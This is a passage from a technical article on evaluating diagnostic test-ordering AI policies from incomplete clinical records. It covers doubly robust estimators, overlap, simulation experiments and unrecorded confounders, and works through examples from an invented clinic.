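The analyst again fits the Q-function backwards from the last step, but more patients can now contribute. The analyst can include patients who also had angiography, with that result hidden, to learn how often a diagnosis from troponin alone would be wrong. During training, the replay can also follow a different policy from the candidate. A candidate that always makes the same choice given the same results produces only one replay per record. If the replay orders tests at random instead, a record with ten results can supply up to 1,024 different sets of visible results, all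 with a known label. These replays can help a flexible model learn how the cost depends on the tests ordered, although they are not independent patients.

Averaging the predictions for all patients on arrival gives the semi-offline direct method. The doubly robust version adds the weighted corrections:

$$\hat J_{\text{semi-DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\hat V_i^1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{im}^t\big(\hat V_{im}^{t+1} - \hat Q_{im}^t\big)\right].$$

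Here $M$ is the number of replays per patient, and $\rho_{im}^t$ is the product of the weights up to step $t$ for patient $i$ in replay $m$. The value function $\hat V$ means the same as before, and its last value, $\hat V_{im}^{T+1}$, is the actual cost $C'_{im}$ of the diagnosis in the replay. Given NUC, NDE and enough overlap, the estimator is consistent if either the ordering model or the Q-function is correct.

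Suppose the analyst at the clinic evaluates the policy of testing only high-risk patients and predicts a 10% error rate for everyone. Low-risk patients all have a weight of 1, so the predictions cancel and leave their 60 actual errors. For the high-risk group, the model predicts 40 errors, and the correction adds another 40, as it did for the policy of testing everyone. The total is 140 errors per thousand patients, or 14%. The estimate is also 14% if the analyst gets the Q-function right but uses a testing probability of 44% for everyone. Neither model has to be right for the low-risk part, because the policy orders no tests for low-risk patients and every one of them had at least that many.

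The Q-function can also use the patient's true label. A classifier must not be given the label it is meant to predict, but the Q-function is used only to evaluate the policy, and neither the agent nor the classifier receives its predictions. The label often makes the cost easier to predict. For example, if a policy is about to stop testing and classify a patient as healthy, her label determines whether the diagnosis will be wrong. Von Kleist and colleagues show that adding the label, or other values that every record contains, makes the doubly robust estimator more precise in large samples without requiring more overlap.

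### Earlier work on testing and treatment

The no-direct-effect assumption comes from research on dynamic testing regimes, which are rules for deciding when to test a patient as her condition changes. Researchers usually study these regimes together with treatment rules. Robins, Orellana and Rotnitzky introduced the term "no direct effect" in this setting in 2008, according to von Kleist and colleagues.

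In that work, *Efficient Estimation of Optimal Regimes Under a No Direct Effect Assumption* (Liu, Shahn and colleagues, 2021) defines the assumption to mean that a test can affect clinical outcomes only by influencing the choice of treatment. This is reasonable when the strategy under evaluation also specifies the treatment, because the analysis then accounts for treatment separately. A diagnostic policy only orders tests and names a condition, so any effect of treatment on its label or on later results counts as a direct effect. An analyst who applied the treatment researchers' definition to a diagnostic AI could easily accept 30-day mortality as a label and get the 15% from the heart-attack example.

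HIV care shows how much the assumption can reduce the data needed. *Emulating a trial of joint dynamic strategies* (Caniglia, Robins, Cain and colleagues, 2019) compared rules for deciding when a patient with HIV is well enough to be monitored less often and when to switch to a new drug regimen. When to switch depends on how often doctors measure the virus in the patient's blood. The paper described a trial that would compare these rules, then emulated it with records from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration.

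Caniglia and colleagues compared reducing the monitoring frequency at a threshold of 350 CD4 immune cells per microliter with doing so at 500, and switching treatment at 1,000 copies of HIV RNA per milliliter with switching at 200. Survival, with or without AIDS, differed little between the strategies. They found that the NDE assumption increased the effective sample size for the estimated risk differences by a factor of 7 to 53. Von Kleist and colleagues describe this as a 50-fold gain in data efficiency, which is roughly the top of that range.

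A gain of this size is plausible for patients with many visits. Without NDE, a single extra blood test can permanently stop a patient's record from matching a strategy, even if her treatment still follows it. NDE allows the extra test to be ignored in that case. Von Kleist and colleagues adapted the HIV estimator to diagnosis and showed that it equals their own weighted estimator in simple settings where the records contain no dead ends. Their version also covers records with dead ends and adds the Q-function.

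### Why no formula gives the most precise estimator

None of these estimators makes full use of NDE. An efficient estimator would have the lowest large-sample variance possible under the assumptions. One way to look for it is to add terms that average zero, which leave the target unchanged but can cancel some of the noise. At the clinic, such a term is

$$\left(\frac{A}{e(H)} - 1\right) g(H, Y),$$

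where $g$ can be any function of the triage rating and the label. With only one test, there is a formula for the best $g$. With several tests, each combination of results supplies its own terms. These terms overlap, and no closed-form expression gives the best mixture. An analyst can search for it with iterative numerical methods, but von Kleist and colleagues describe them as difficult to implement and computationally demanding.

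Liu and colleagues instead approximate the best mixture with a large but manageable set of terms, and call the result nearly efficient. Von Kleist and colleagues show how to adapt this method to diagnosis, but it allows only one possible test at each step. It also requires clinicians to have sometimes ordered that test for every kind of patient, even those whom the candidate policy would leave untested. Liu and colleagues tried the method only with a single test at a single time.

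The semi-offline doubly robust estimator uses a smaller set of terms, for which the best mixture does have a formula. It is less precise than an efficient estimator would be, but it allows several tests per step and needs less overlap. In his 2025 thesis, von Kleist lists a fully efficient estimator under the weaker overlap condition as an open problem.

### Records that do not show the order of tests

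The methods above assume that the records show when clinicians placed each order, but a hospital database may contain only the final results, with no reliable sequence. Von Kleist and colleagues address this case in their paper on static features, which are values that stay the same throughout testing. A genetic variant is static, and a blood value may be close enough to static over an hour. The agent can then put off an expensive test, see whether a cheaper one is enough, and still measure the same value later if it is not.

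Offline reinforcement learning needs a probability for each successive order, so it cannot be applied directly to records that omit the sequence of tests. Some earlier researchers assumed that clinicians had ordered the recorded tests in a random sequence. Von Kleist and colleagues point out that this gives an unbiased estimate only if results are missing completely at random (MCAR). The semi-offline approach requires only information about which results are available, because the replay creates its own sequence.

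The price is a stricter condition on why results are missing. Let $R$ be the set of tests in a record and $X_o$ the values that every record contains. The usual missing-at-random (MAR) condition lets the choice of tests depend on any result in the record:

$$P(R = r \mid X(1)) = P\big(R = r \mid X_i(1) \text{ for every test } i \text{ in } r\big).$$

The static estimators require the simpler condition

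$$P(R = r \mid X(1)) = P(R = r \mid X_o).$$

For a policy that always makes the same choices, the weight can then be a single fraction instead of a product over steps. If $R'$ is the set of tests that the policy ends up ordering, the weight is $1/P(R \ge R' \mid X_o)$ for patients who had at least those tests and zero for everyone else.

The simpler condition would hold at the clinic, where the decision to test depends on a triage rating that every record contains. It fails for the chest-pain patients, because their chance of angiography depends on their troponin result, which one record in five lacks. Doctors commonly choose a test because of an earlier result, so the condition rules out much of ordinary diagnostic practice. It would become plausible if every past patient had a troponin result, because troponin would then be part of $X_o$. The candidate policy could still skip troponin for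 some patients, since $X_o$ only has to be complete in the past records.

Von Kleist suggests that future work could use a model in which each test order depends on all the results obtained so far. Such a model would be closer to how doctors work, but it is hard to fit when the sequence of tests is unknown. A patient with both troponin and angiography results might have had angiography because her troponin was high, or her doctor might have ordered both at once.

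## Overlap, and how the estimators performed against known answers

A weighted estimate can use a past patient's record only if clinicians gave the patient at least the tests that the candidate policy would have ordered. A hospital learns more from evaluating a policy that departs from current practice than from one that follows it closely, but it has fewer usable records.

### Where clinical records are thin

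Von Kleist and colleagues point out that medical data often fail to meet the overlap conditions because doctors tend to follow similar paths. A strict protocol pushes ordering probabilities towards 0 or 1, and 0 is the more harmful extreme. If every patient with chest pain gets a troponin test, an analyst who accepts the no-direct-effect assumption (NDE) can hide some of the results and evaluate a policy that skips the test. But when low-risk patients never get a CT scan, the records contain no results with which to evaluate a policy that orders one for them.

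Past records usually contain some invasive tests, but not many. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a study of Alzheimer's risk. Standard care relies on cognitive tests and blood markers, and doctors take spinal fluid mainly from high-risk patients. To estimate whether spinal fluid would help diagnose other patients, a researcher has only a few records, each with a large weight.

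Hiding extra results (the semi-offline approach) helps least with policies that order many tests. Von Kleist and colleagues call these policies "data-hungry". The table starts with 100,000 records and uses the earlier example of ten tests, each ordered independently for half of patients.

| Tests the policy orders | Usable records, semi-offline | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 |
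| 8 | 391 | 256 |
| 10 | 98 | 1,024 |

Exact matching and using only fully tested patients each leave about 98 records in every row, so the semi-offline method's advantage falls from a factor of 256 to none.

An analyst should look for gaps in overlap before looking at the estimate. The analyst can replay the policy on each record, note the fitted probability that clinicians ordered at least what the policy would order, and list the kinds of patients for whom it is close to zero. Summary measures can miss a complete gap. Suppose the invented clinic had never tested its 600 low-risk patients. For a policy of testing everyone, the 320 tested high-risk patients would each have a weight of 1.25, so the effective sample size would be 320, higher than the 286 from the clinic's actual records. The average weight would reveal the gap, since it would be 0.4 instead of 1. But normalizing the weights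 forces their average to 1, which hides the gap. The estimated error rate would then be 20%, which is correct for high-risk patients but uses no data on low-risk patients.

Replays can also hide gaps. Once a replay blocks a request, the analyst doesn't see what the policy would have ordered next, and so may miss a second gap. Von Kleist and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt existing overlap checks to semi-offline weights.

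### Five experiments with simulated patients

To get known answers, von Kleist and colleagues simulated patients with complete data and then deleted some results. They could then run each agent on the complete data and compare the answer with estimates from the incomplete data.

Each simulated patient had one free measurement and two tests, which clinicians could order at each of three time steps. A test cost 1 and a wrong classification cost 12. The classifier made a prediction at every step. Of the 100,000 records, 30% went to training the agent and classifier, 30% to fitting the ordering model and the Q-function, and 40% to the evaluation.

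The experiments used three agents. One ordered each paid test with 50% probability, one always ordered both, and one learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The five experiments differed in how the simulated clinicians ordered tests and in which assumption failed.

| Experiment | How clinicians ordered the paid tests | Assumption broken | Fully tested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly according to the free measurement | None | 11.7% |
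| 2 | At random, 20% of the time | Overlap for full testing | 0.007% |
| 3 | One always, the other according to recorded values | Overlap for exact matching | 7.1% |
| 4 | One always, the other according to its own earlier values, recorded or not | No unobserved confounding (NUC) | 9.6% |
| 5 | According to recorded values, with each order changing later values | NDE | 11.7% |

In the first experiment, clinicians ordered each test on arrival for about 69% of patients whose free measurement was average, but for only 10% of those one standard deviation above average. Three of the shortcuts described earlier gave badly biased estimates (mean imputation, blocking, and complete-case analysis, which keeps only fully tested patients). Blocking and complete-case analysis converged on wrong values as the sample grew.

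All the weighted estimators approached the true cost. The semi-offline version needed the fewest records to do so for the agent that ordered tests half the time. For the agent that ordered everything, the three kinds of weighting performed identically and converged more slowly. The semi-offline doubly robust estimator was accurate, and it stayed close to the true cost even when the researchers deliberately misspecified either the ordering model or the Q-function. The direct method was slightly off, possibly because its Q-function had the wrong form.

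This test was favorable in that the fitted ordering model had exactly the same form as the rule that generated the orders, except where the researchers deliberately misspecified it. No hospital analyst can count on such a match. The researchers also misspecified only one model at a time, so the experiment doesn't address the case where both models are wrong, in which Kang and Schafer's doubly robust estimates performed badly.

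Von Kleist and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals in these experiments are too narrow. They resampled the patients but did not refit the models for each resample, because that would have taken too much computing. The problem is worst for the direct method. A hospital that copied this procedure could mistake a small chance difference between two agents for a real one.

### When overlap fails

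In the second experiment, clinicians ordered each test at random, so there was no confounding to correct. But a patient was fully tested only if all six orders were made, each with a probability of 20%, and the chance of that was about 0.006% ($0.2^6$). At the reported rate of 0.007%, the 40,000 evaluation records would contain about three such patients. Every weighted estimator failed for the agent that always ordered both tests.

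The agent that ordered tests half the time was easier to evaluate, because a typical replay needed about three of the six results. Exact matching and semi-offline weighting both lost some accuracy, but less than weighting the fully tested patients did. An analyst could still use a Q-function to get an estimate for the first agent, but with three fully tested patients, that estimate would depend mostly on how the model extrapolated.

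In the third experiment, clinicians always ordered one of the paid tests, so no record matched a decision to skip it. Exact matching failed completely for the two agents that could skip the test, while the other weighted estimators remained accurate. For the agent that ordered tests at random, this test multiplied every record's weight by the same factor, $0.5^3$, because every record included it at all three steps. Normalizing the weights removed that factor, so exact matching must have estimated the cost of a different policy, one that always orders this test and chooses the other at random, and more records would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

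### When the assumptions about ordering and testing fail

The fourth experiment violated NUC by making orders for one test depend on that test's earlier values, even when those values had not been recorded. All the weighted estimators still appeared to do well. For the agent that always ordered both tests, this is expected in theory, because fully tested patients have all their earlier values on record. Theory does not guarantee it for the agent that ordered tests half the time, but the semi-offline estimate was still close to the truth.

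Von Kleist and colleagues warn that violations may do more harm in practice than in their simulation, and the design of the simulation supports this. Each new value kept only a fifth of the previous one, and the rest was mostly noise, so knowing the hidden reason for an order helped little in predicting the test result. In a hospital, a hidden reason such as a patient's grey complexion could predict the result much better, so this experiment is weak evidence that hospitals can ignore the problem.

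Violating NDE caused much larger errors. In the fifth experiment, each test that clinicians ordered raised all of the patient's underlying values at the next step by 0.5, on a scale where values had a standard deviation of 1 on arrival. Only exact matching came close to the true cost, though it was still slightly off, possibly because some sequences of orders were too rare. Every other estimator, including the semi-offline doubly robust one, was far from the true cost. However, the simulated shift was large, and a blood draw would change a patient far less.

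### Credit and income data

In their work on features that do not change during testing, von Kleist and colleagues ran similar simulations with agents that ordered each paid test 10% or 90% of the time. With the 10% agent, semi-offline weighting converged much faster than weighting fully tested patients, but with the 90% agent the two methods were almost indistinguishable.

They also tried a hybrid for missing not at random (MNAR) data, in which the reason for a test may be a value missing from some records. The hybrid uses only patients who have the extra values needed to correct for that reason, then hides any other values the policy would not have ordered. For the 10% agent, it was still faster than using only fully tested patients, but its advantage was smaller than in the missing-at-random (MAR) experiment because it discards more records.

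Two further experiments used real data, HELOC (home equity lines of credit) and Income. The semi-offline estimates largely agreed with the true costs, though the direct method was slightly biased. These datasets have more realistic relationships between features than the simulated patients. However, the researchers created the missing values themselves using a logistic regression, and then fitted an ordering model of the same form. The experiments are therefore a good check that the formulas work on real feature values, but they don't show whether a hospital's records contain its clinicians' reasons for ordering tests.

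### Why a rare test can look uninformative

Scarce data can also bias the comparison between tests. Kobayashi and colleagues study policies scored by the diagnostic uncertainty left after testing plus the cost of the tests. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when the diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when two diagnoses are equally likely.

Suppose thousands of records show that 80% of patients with an abnormal blood test have a disease. The uncertainty about whether such a patient has the disease is 0.72 bits. Suppose also that a spinal-fluid test is so rare that the records fit two possibilities equally well: either 60% of patients with an abnormal result have the disease, or all of them do. A model that averages these possibilities would also predict 80%, so the two tests would look equally informative. But the uncertainty after an abnormal spinal-fluid result is either 0.97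 bits or zero, which averages 0.49. The other 0.24 of the model's 0.72 bits come from the lack of records and would disappear if more patients had the test.

In general, for a patient with visible results $s$, records $D$ and an unknown true disease rate $\theta$ among such patients,

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid s, D)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid s, \theta) \mid D\big]}_{\text{due to the patient}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid s, D)}_{\text{due to scarce records}}.$$

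The last term is never negative, so scoring policies by total uncertainty penalizes those that order rare tests. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss from choosing the wrong policy is at most the difference between the last terms of the best policy and the chosen one. The penalty can therefore lead the analyst to the wrong policy only when the best policy relies on rarer kinds of record than the chosen one. Kobayashi and colleagues propose scoring policies by the middle term alone.

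Computing that term requires a range of plausible disease rates, not just a single prediction. The researchers get the prediction from a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, pretrained on a wide variety of tables. Given the patient records as context, the model predicts the label of a new row without further training.

One method of getting the range simulates additional patients, updates the prediction after each, and records where it settles. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible disease rates. (The updates use a formula called a copula.) A second method, the predictive central limit theorem, looks back at the existing records instead. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the prediction when the model receives the $k$th record, the estimated variance of the true rate around the current prediction is

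$$\frac{V_n}{n}, \qquad V_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2.$$

If predictions still change a lot after many records, the range of plausible rates is wide. The analyst draws rates from this range, computes the entropy for each, and averages the results. Semi-offline weights then correct for the missing tests. The method uses only weighting, and a doubly robust version is left for future work.

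The evaluation used three families of simulated data, each with five measurements that were always present and five laboratory tests that could be missing. All methods received the true ordering probabilities, so the comparison isolates the effect of scarce records. Scores based on total uncertainty consistently undervalued the laboratory tests, and the corrected scores had much less of this bias.

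The methods differed more in their 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The second method had the best coverage. The copula method, refitting the model to resampled records, and a version of the second method that treated errors for different patients as independent all gave intervals that were too narrow. That last version had almost the same bias as the second method, but it understated the uncertainty about a whole policy because errors for similar patients tend to go in the same direction and don't average out.

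More accurate estimates did little to improve the choice of policy. With 40% of laboratory values missing, the second method ranked pairs of policies correctly more often than the uncorrected score by 0.4, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points in the three families, and the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. On public datasets with artificially deleted values, the correction did not improve the choice of policy by a statistically significant amount. In two of those datasets, one on incomes and one on house prices, the estimators ranked pairs correctly less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the best policies in those two datasets led to the rarest combinations of results, where the scores were most pessimistic.

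The task closest to clinical practice used intensive-care records, in which the missing tests were ones that staff had not ordered. The aim was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the 24 hours after a two-day window. Policies could order six panels, such as blood gases, lactate and liver tests. The correction reduced the bias, and the second method's intervals again had good coverage, but the ranking of policies did not improve.

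The reference value in the sepsis task came from the uncorrected score applied to 10,000 samples, while the estimates used 500 to 1,500. This comparison fairly measures the effect of having fewer records, but it can't reveal errors that both calculations share, such as any caused by assuming that orders depended only on age, sex and vital signs. Neither this study nor the experiments by von Kleist and colleagues compared an estimate with the results of a later trial or deployment.

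The corrected score describes how useful a test would be to a classifier that used the true disease rates. A hospital that trained its classifier on the same scarce records would not know those rates, so its early results with a rare test could be closer to the uncorrected score. The correction therefore seems more useful for deciding which test deserves further study than for predicting misdiagnoses in the near term.

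### Measurements that clinicians never took

If clinicians never took a measurement, even unlimited records may not be enough to determine how useful it would be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* demonstrates this with a quantity that varies over four equally spaced times. The label is the average of the four values, and the records contain only the label and the first value. A researcher wants to know how well the two middle values would predict the label.

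The model assumes that values have a variance of 1 and that the correlation between any two depends only on how far apart they are. Let $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ be the correlations between values one, two and three steps apart. The records reveal only two facts about them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Z_0, Y) = \frac{1 + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3}{4}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{4 + 6\rho_1 + 4\rho_2 + 2\rho_3}{16}.$$

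Two equations can't determine three unknowns. If we add a small amount to $\rho_1$ and $\rho_3$ and subtract twice that amount from $\rho_2$, both equations still hold, but the information in the two middle values overlaps by a different amount. In the paper's example, the middle values would explain 68% of the variation in the label under one set of correlations and 83% under another. Both sets produce exactly the same records, so neither a larger sample nor a better model could distinguish them.

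In this example, new measurements would only need to provide $\rho_1$, because the two equations would then give the other correlations. A study could learn $\rho_1$ by taking two consecutive readings from some patients, without measuring everyone at all four times. The required sample size depends on how fine a comparison the researcher wants to make. In the paper's analyses of sleep and heart-rhythm recordings, it was easier to distinguish broad layouts, such as spread-out or bunched measurements, than to find the best exact times.

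If clinicians at the invented clinic had tested no low-risk patients, there would be even more uncertainty. Without further assumptions, any number of the 600 low-risk diagnoses could be wrong under a policy that tests everyone, so its error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 68%. The estimate for a policy that tests only high-risk patients would still be 14%, because clinicians sometimes made each of the choices it calls for. The analyst could report that figure and recommend a small study of testing in the low-risk group.

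An analyst can also estimate the effect of a smaller change, such as clinicians ordering a test slightly more often. Suppose the clinic, with its original records, raised the odds of testing each patient by 10%. The testing rate would rise from 20% to 21.6% in the low-risk group and from 80% to 81.5% in the high-risk group. Per thousand patients, this means about 15 more tests and two fewer wrong diagnoses. The analyst would use weights between 0.93 and 1.08, compared with weights of up to 5 for testing everyone.

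This question also avoids the overlap problem. Raising odds of zero by 10% leaves them at zero, so clinicians would still not test a group they had never tested, and the analyst needs no results from testing that group. But the answer applies only to small changes. The first 15 extra tests prevent one wrong diagnosis per eight tests, whereas testing all 560 untested patients would prevent one per 13 or so, because most of them are low-risk.

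## The no-unobserved-confounding condition and how clinical practice breaks it

An analyst can look for gaps in overlap by counting how often clinicians ordered each test for each kind of patient, but those counts can't reveal that a doctor ordered a test because the patient looked grey and then wrote down only "chest pain". The weighted, outcome-model and doubly robust estimates of the invented clinic's 11% error rate all depend on the assumption that doctors had no unrecorded reasons like this one for ordering tests.

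### What the condition requires

No unobserved confounding (NUC) means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the decision to order a test is unrelated to anything else about their health. Von Kleist and colleagues state it as

$$A^t \perp\!\!\!\perp (U^0, \dots, U^{t-1}) \mid H^t,$$

where $A^t$ is the set of tests ordered at step $t$, the $U$s are the patient's underlying values up to that point (measured or not), $H^t$ is the recorded history, and the symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of". They also rule out any other hidden cause that links an order to the patient's later values or label. For a single test, the condition is

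$$P(A = 1 \mid H, X(1), Y) = P(A = 1 \mid H).$$

Someone who knew the test result and the diagnosis in advance would be no better at predicting the order than someone who had only the record.

NUC amounts to the missing-at-random condition (MAR) when testing leaves patients unchanged, but not when tests have effects. If a hospital flipped a coin to decide who gets angiography, NUC would hold because the coin flip is unrelated to anyone's health. But angiography can cause bleeding, so a patient's next blood count may depend on whether they had the procedure, leaving no single missing value for MAR to describe.

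Good modelling also cannot make up for a violation of NUC. The analyst who left the triage rating out of the ordering model could fix the mistake by putting it back, but no choice of model would have helped if the nurses had never recorded the rating.

Test results and disease can share unrecorded causes without breaking the condition. Years of smoking can narrow the coronary arteries, which angiography would show, and can also lead to a heart attack. An estimate from records that omit smoking can still be valid if clinicians didn't use smoking history when ordering tests. The condition fails when a doctor asks about smoking, orders angiography because of the answer, and doesn't record the answer.

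### A hidden sign at the invented clinic

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 600 low-risk patients look ill, but nobody records this. Doctors test most of them, and the diagnosis from the test is wrong more often for these patients than for the other 500.

| Low-risk patients | Number | Tested | Wrong diagnoses among those tested | Wrong diagnoses if all were tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 100 | 70 | 14 | 20 |
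| Do not look ill | 500 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | 120 | 15 | 30 |

The high-risk group is unchanged, with 64 wrong diagnoses among the 320 tested patients and 80 if all 400 were tested. A policy that tests everyone therefore still has a true error rate of 11%.

The analyst sees only the bottom row. With the same weights as before, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{15}{0.2} + \frac{64}{0.8}\right) = \frac{75 + 80}{1000} = 15.5\%.$$

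The weighted group contains 350 low-risk patients who look ill, but the clinic had only 100. An outcome model fitted to the tested patients predicts an error rate of 12.5% for low-risk patients, which again gives 75 wrong diagnoses and an estimate of 15.5%. These predictions exactly match the 15 errors among tested low-risk patients, so the doubly robust correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is also 15.5%.

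The agreement between the three methods is not evidence that 15.5% is right, because they all use the same 120 people to represent the 600. The usual checks also pass, since the weights average 1 and the weighted group is 60% low-risk, like the full cohort. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around 15.5%.

Recording the sign would solve the problem. The ordering probabilities would be 70% for low-risk patients who look ill and 10% for the others. The low-risk group would then contribute $14/0.7 + 1/0.1 = 30$ wrong diagnoses, and the estimate would return to 11%.

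The error is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patients who look ill have the disease and 20 of the other 500 do too, which keeps the low-risk rate at 10%. The clinicians' own choices then lead to wrong diagnoses for 14.5% of patients. A hospital that believed the 15.5% figure would reject the candidate policy as slightly worse than its doctors, even though the policy would prevent 35 wrong diagnoses per thousand patients.

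An analyst with everyone's diagnosis could notice a warning in these records, because the disease is present in 25% of tested low-risk patients and 6% of untested ones. But suppose the sign marked only people for whom the test works badly, and 10% of both groups had the disease. The analyst would see no gap, and the estimate would still be 15.5%. The records would look just like those of another clinic, where doctors chose at random which low-risk patients to test and the test gave a wrong diagnosis for 12.5% of them. The true error rate is 11% at the first clinic and 15.5% at the second, so no method that uses only the records could be right about both.

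*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) states that when the decision to order a test depends on the quantity the test measures, one can't learn from the records how that quantity is distributed among untested patients.

### When the bias flatters the candidate policy

Among patients with the same history, the average cost for those whom clinicians tested differs from the average if all were tested by

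$$\mathbb{E}[C(1) \mid A = 1, H] - \mathbb{E}[C(1) \mid H] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, C(1) \mid H)}{e(H)}.$$

For the clinic's low-risk patients, the covariance is 0.015 and the ordering probability is 0.2, so the gap is 7.5 percentage points. These patients make up 60% of the clinic, which gives the overall error of 4.5 points. A hidden fact therefore causes error only if it is related to both the orders and the cost, and the same covariance causes a larger error when clinicians rarely order the test.

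The covariance is positive when clinicians favor testing patients whose diagnosis would be wrong even with the test, and this makes the candidate policy look worse than it is. The covariance is negative when they avoid testing such patients. Suppose the hidden fact is a condition that makes the test unreliable, and doctors know this and therefore test only 10 of the 100 affected patients and 110 of the others. The analyst would expect about four wrong diagnoses among the 120 tested, and the estimate would fall to 10.1%. Even if doctors tested none of the affected patients, it would fall only to 9.2%, because the diagnosis is still wrong for 2% of the others and for a fifth of the high-risk group.

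Policies that order fewer tests can benefit much more from unobserved confounding. In the earlier example of patients who look ill, a policy that tests only the high-risk group has a true error rate of 14%. Exact matching evaluates it with the 480 untested low-risk patients, who are healthier than the low-risk group as a whole because doctors tested most of those who looked ill. Only 30 of the 480 have the disease, and with each counted 1.25 times, the estimated error rate is 11.75%. The analyst would prefer this policy to testing everyone, which has an estimated error rate of 15.5%, even though the true rate for testing everyone is three percentage points lower than the policy's.

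The semi-offline estimator gives the correct 14% because it hides the extra results and uses all 600 low-risk patients. It still gives 15.5% for testing everyone, so the ranking remains wrong. An AI that cuts back on testing could look safe because clinicians had spotted the sick patients for reasons that neither the AI nor the analyst can see.

### Sorting the reasons for an order

The most harmful reasons are facts about the patient that clinicians learned but nobody recorded. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how much trouble a patient seems to have breathing. A patient's account can matter just as much, for instance if she says that the pain feels like her last heart attack.

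A patient may also bring results from another hospital, and a doctor who reads an outside scan on paper will know things that the hospital's own database lacks. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) didn't study test orders, but it measured how much information disappears when a record covers only some of a patient's care. The order in which two diagnoses appeared was visible for 76.8% of pairs in complete MIMIC-IV histories, but for only 12.9% when a quarter of the encounters were kept. When the researchers instead removed a similar amount of data by dropping whole patients, 91.9% of the relationships remained detectable.

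Advice from a colleague often leaves no record either. A nurse may tell a doctor that she is worried about a patient, and the doctor orders a test. Sometimes the worry can be inferred. Shahin and colleagues cite CONCERN, an early warning system that predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' surveillance notes. An analyst could use such patterns as an imperfect stand-in for the conversation.

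Other reasons for testing or not testing a patient come from the hospital or the doctor. They help an evaluation when they are unrelated to the patient's health, because the patients who are tested and those who are not are then otherwise alike. The table gives examples of how each reason could instead harm the evaluation.

| Reason for ordering or skipping a test | How it could become harmful |
|---|---|
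| Staffing | Busy staff save the test for patients who look worst |
| Time of day | Tests at night go to patients who are getting worse |
| Order sets (bundles of tests that a doctor requests together) | Doctors choose the bundle according to an unrecorded suspicion |
| Financial incentives | Doctors with a stake in the laboratory see sicker patients |
| Fear of lawsuits | Doctors worry most about patients who look ill |

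*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds, while patients with worrying signs may be tested at other hours. Researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of sicker patients. An analyst can include the clock time in the ordering model because it is usually in the record, but the record may not include the worrying sign that led to a test at 3 am.

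Fear of lawsuits seems to be common. Von Kleist cites a US survey in which 91% of physicians believed that doctors frequently order unnecessary tests or procedures to avoid malpractice suits. He also notes that doctors may order tests to satisfy patients. This need not cause bias if some patients simply like having tests, but it could if a patient insists because she feels that something is wrong.

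Refusals need to be judged case by case. One patient declines a scan because she feels better, another because he is too weak to travel to the scanner, and a third because of the price. The first reason suggests better health and the second suggests worse, but an evaluator can't tell which reason applied if the record contains only the word "declined".

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) found that neighborhood disadvantage influenced both which patients visited and which tests doctors ordered for them. Correcting for both influences roughly doubled the estimated effect of neighborhood disadvantage on HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. If the record includes the patient's neighborhood, an analyst evaluating a test-ordering AI can adjust for its effect on orders. But reweighting the patients who came to the clinic can't correct for unrecorded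 differences between them and people who never came.

### Test orders as signs of illness

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest study of what test orders indicate about patients. It covers 669,452 people treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the presence of the test in a patient's record, regardless of the result, predicted survival three years later after adjustment for age, sex and race.

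For example, after the same adjustment, the odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients who had a white blood cell count as for those who did not. Patients with a normal result at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is sick. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction.

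Some orders were bad signs, but for 22 tests, patients who had the test survived at higher rates than those who did not. These tests included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. The direction of the bias could therefore differ between tests within one candidate policy.

This is strong evidence that test orders are related to health, as we would expect because clinicians are supposed to order tests for patients who need them. It is weaker evidence against NUC because Agniel and colleagues adjusted for only three characteristics, while an analyst evaluating an AI would also have vital signs, diagnoses and earlier results. They found that the clinical setting explained some of the link between the hour of a test and survival, since early-morning tests are more common among inpatients. A fuller record would probably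 explain more, though the study can't show how much.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in 10,000 patients who had anesthesia. Patients rated class 4 (severe illness) on the standard physical-status scale had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in class 1. This rating recorded a clinician's overall judgment, so an analyst could adjust for it. The clinic's doctors made a similar judgment about the 100 patients who looked ill but did not record it.

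### The tone of intensive-care notes

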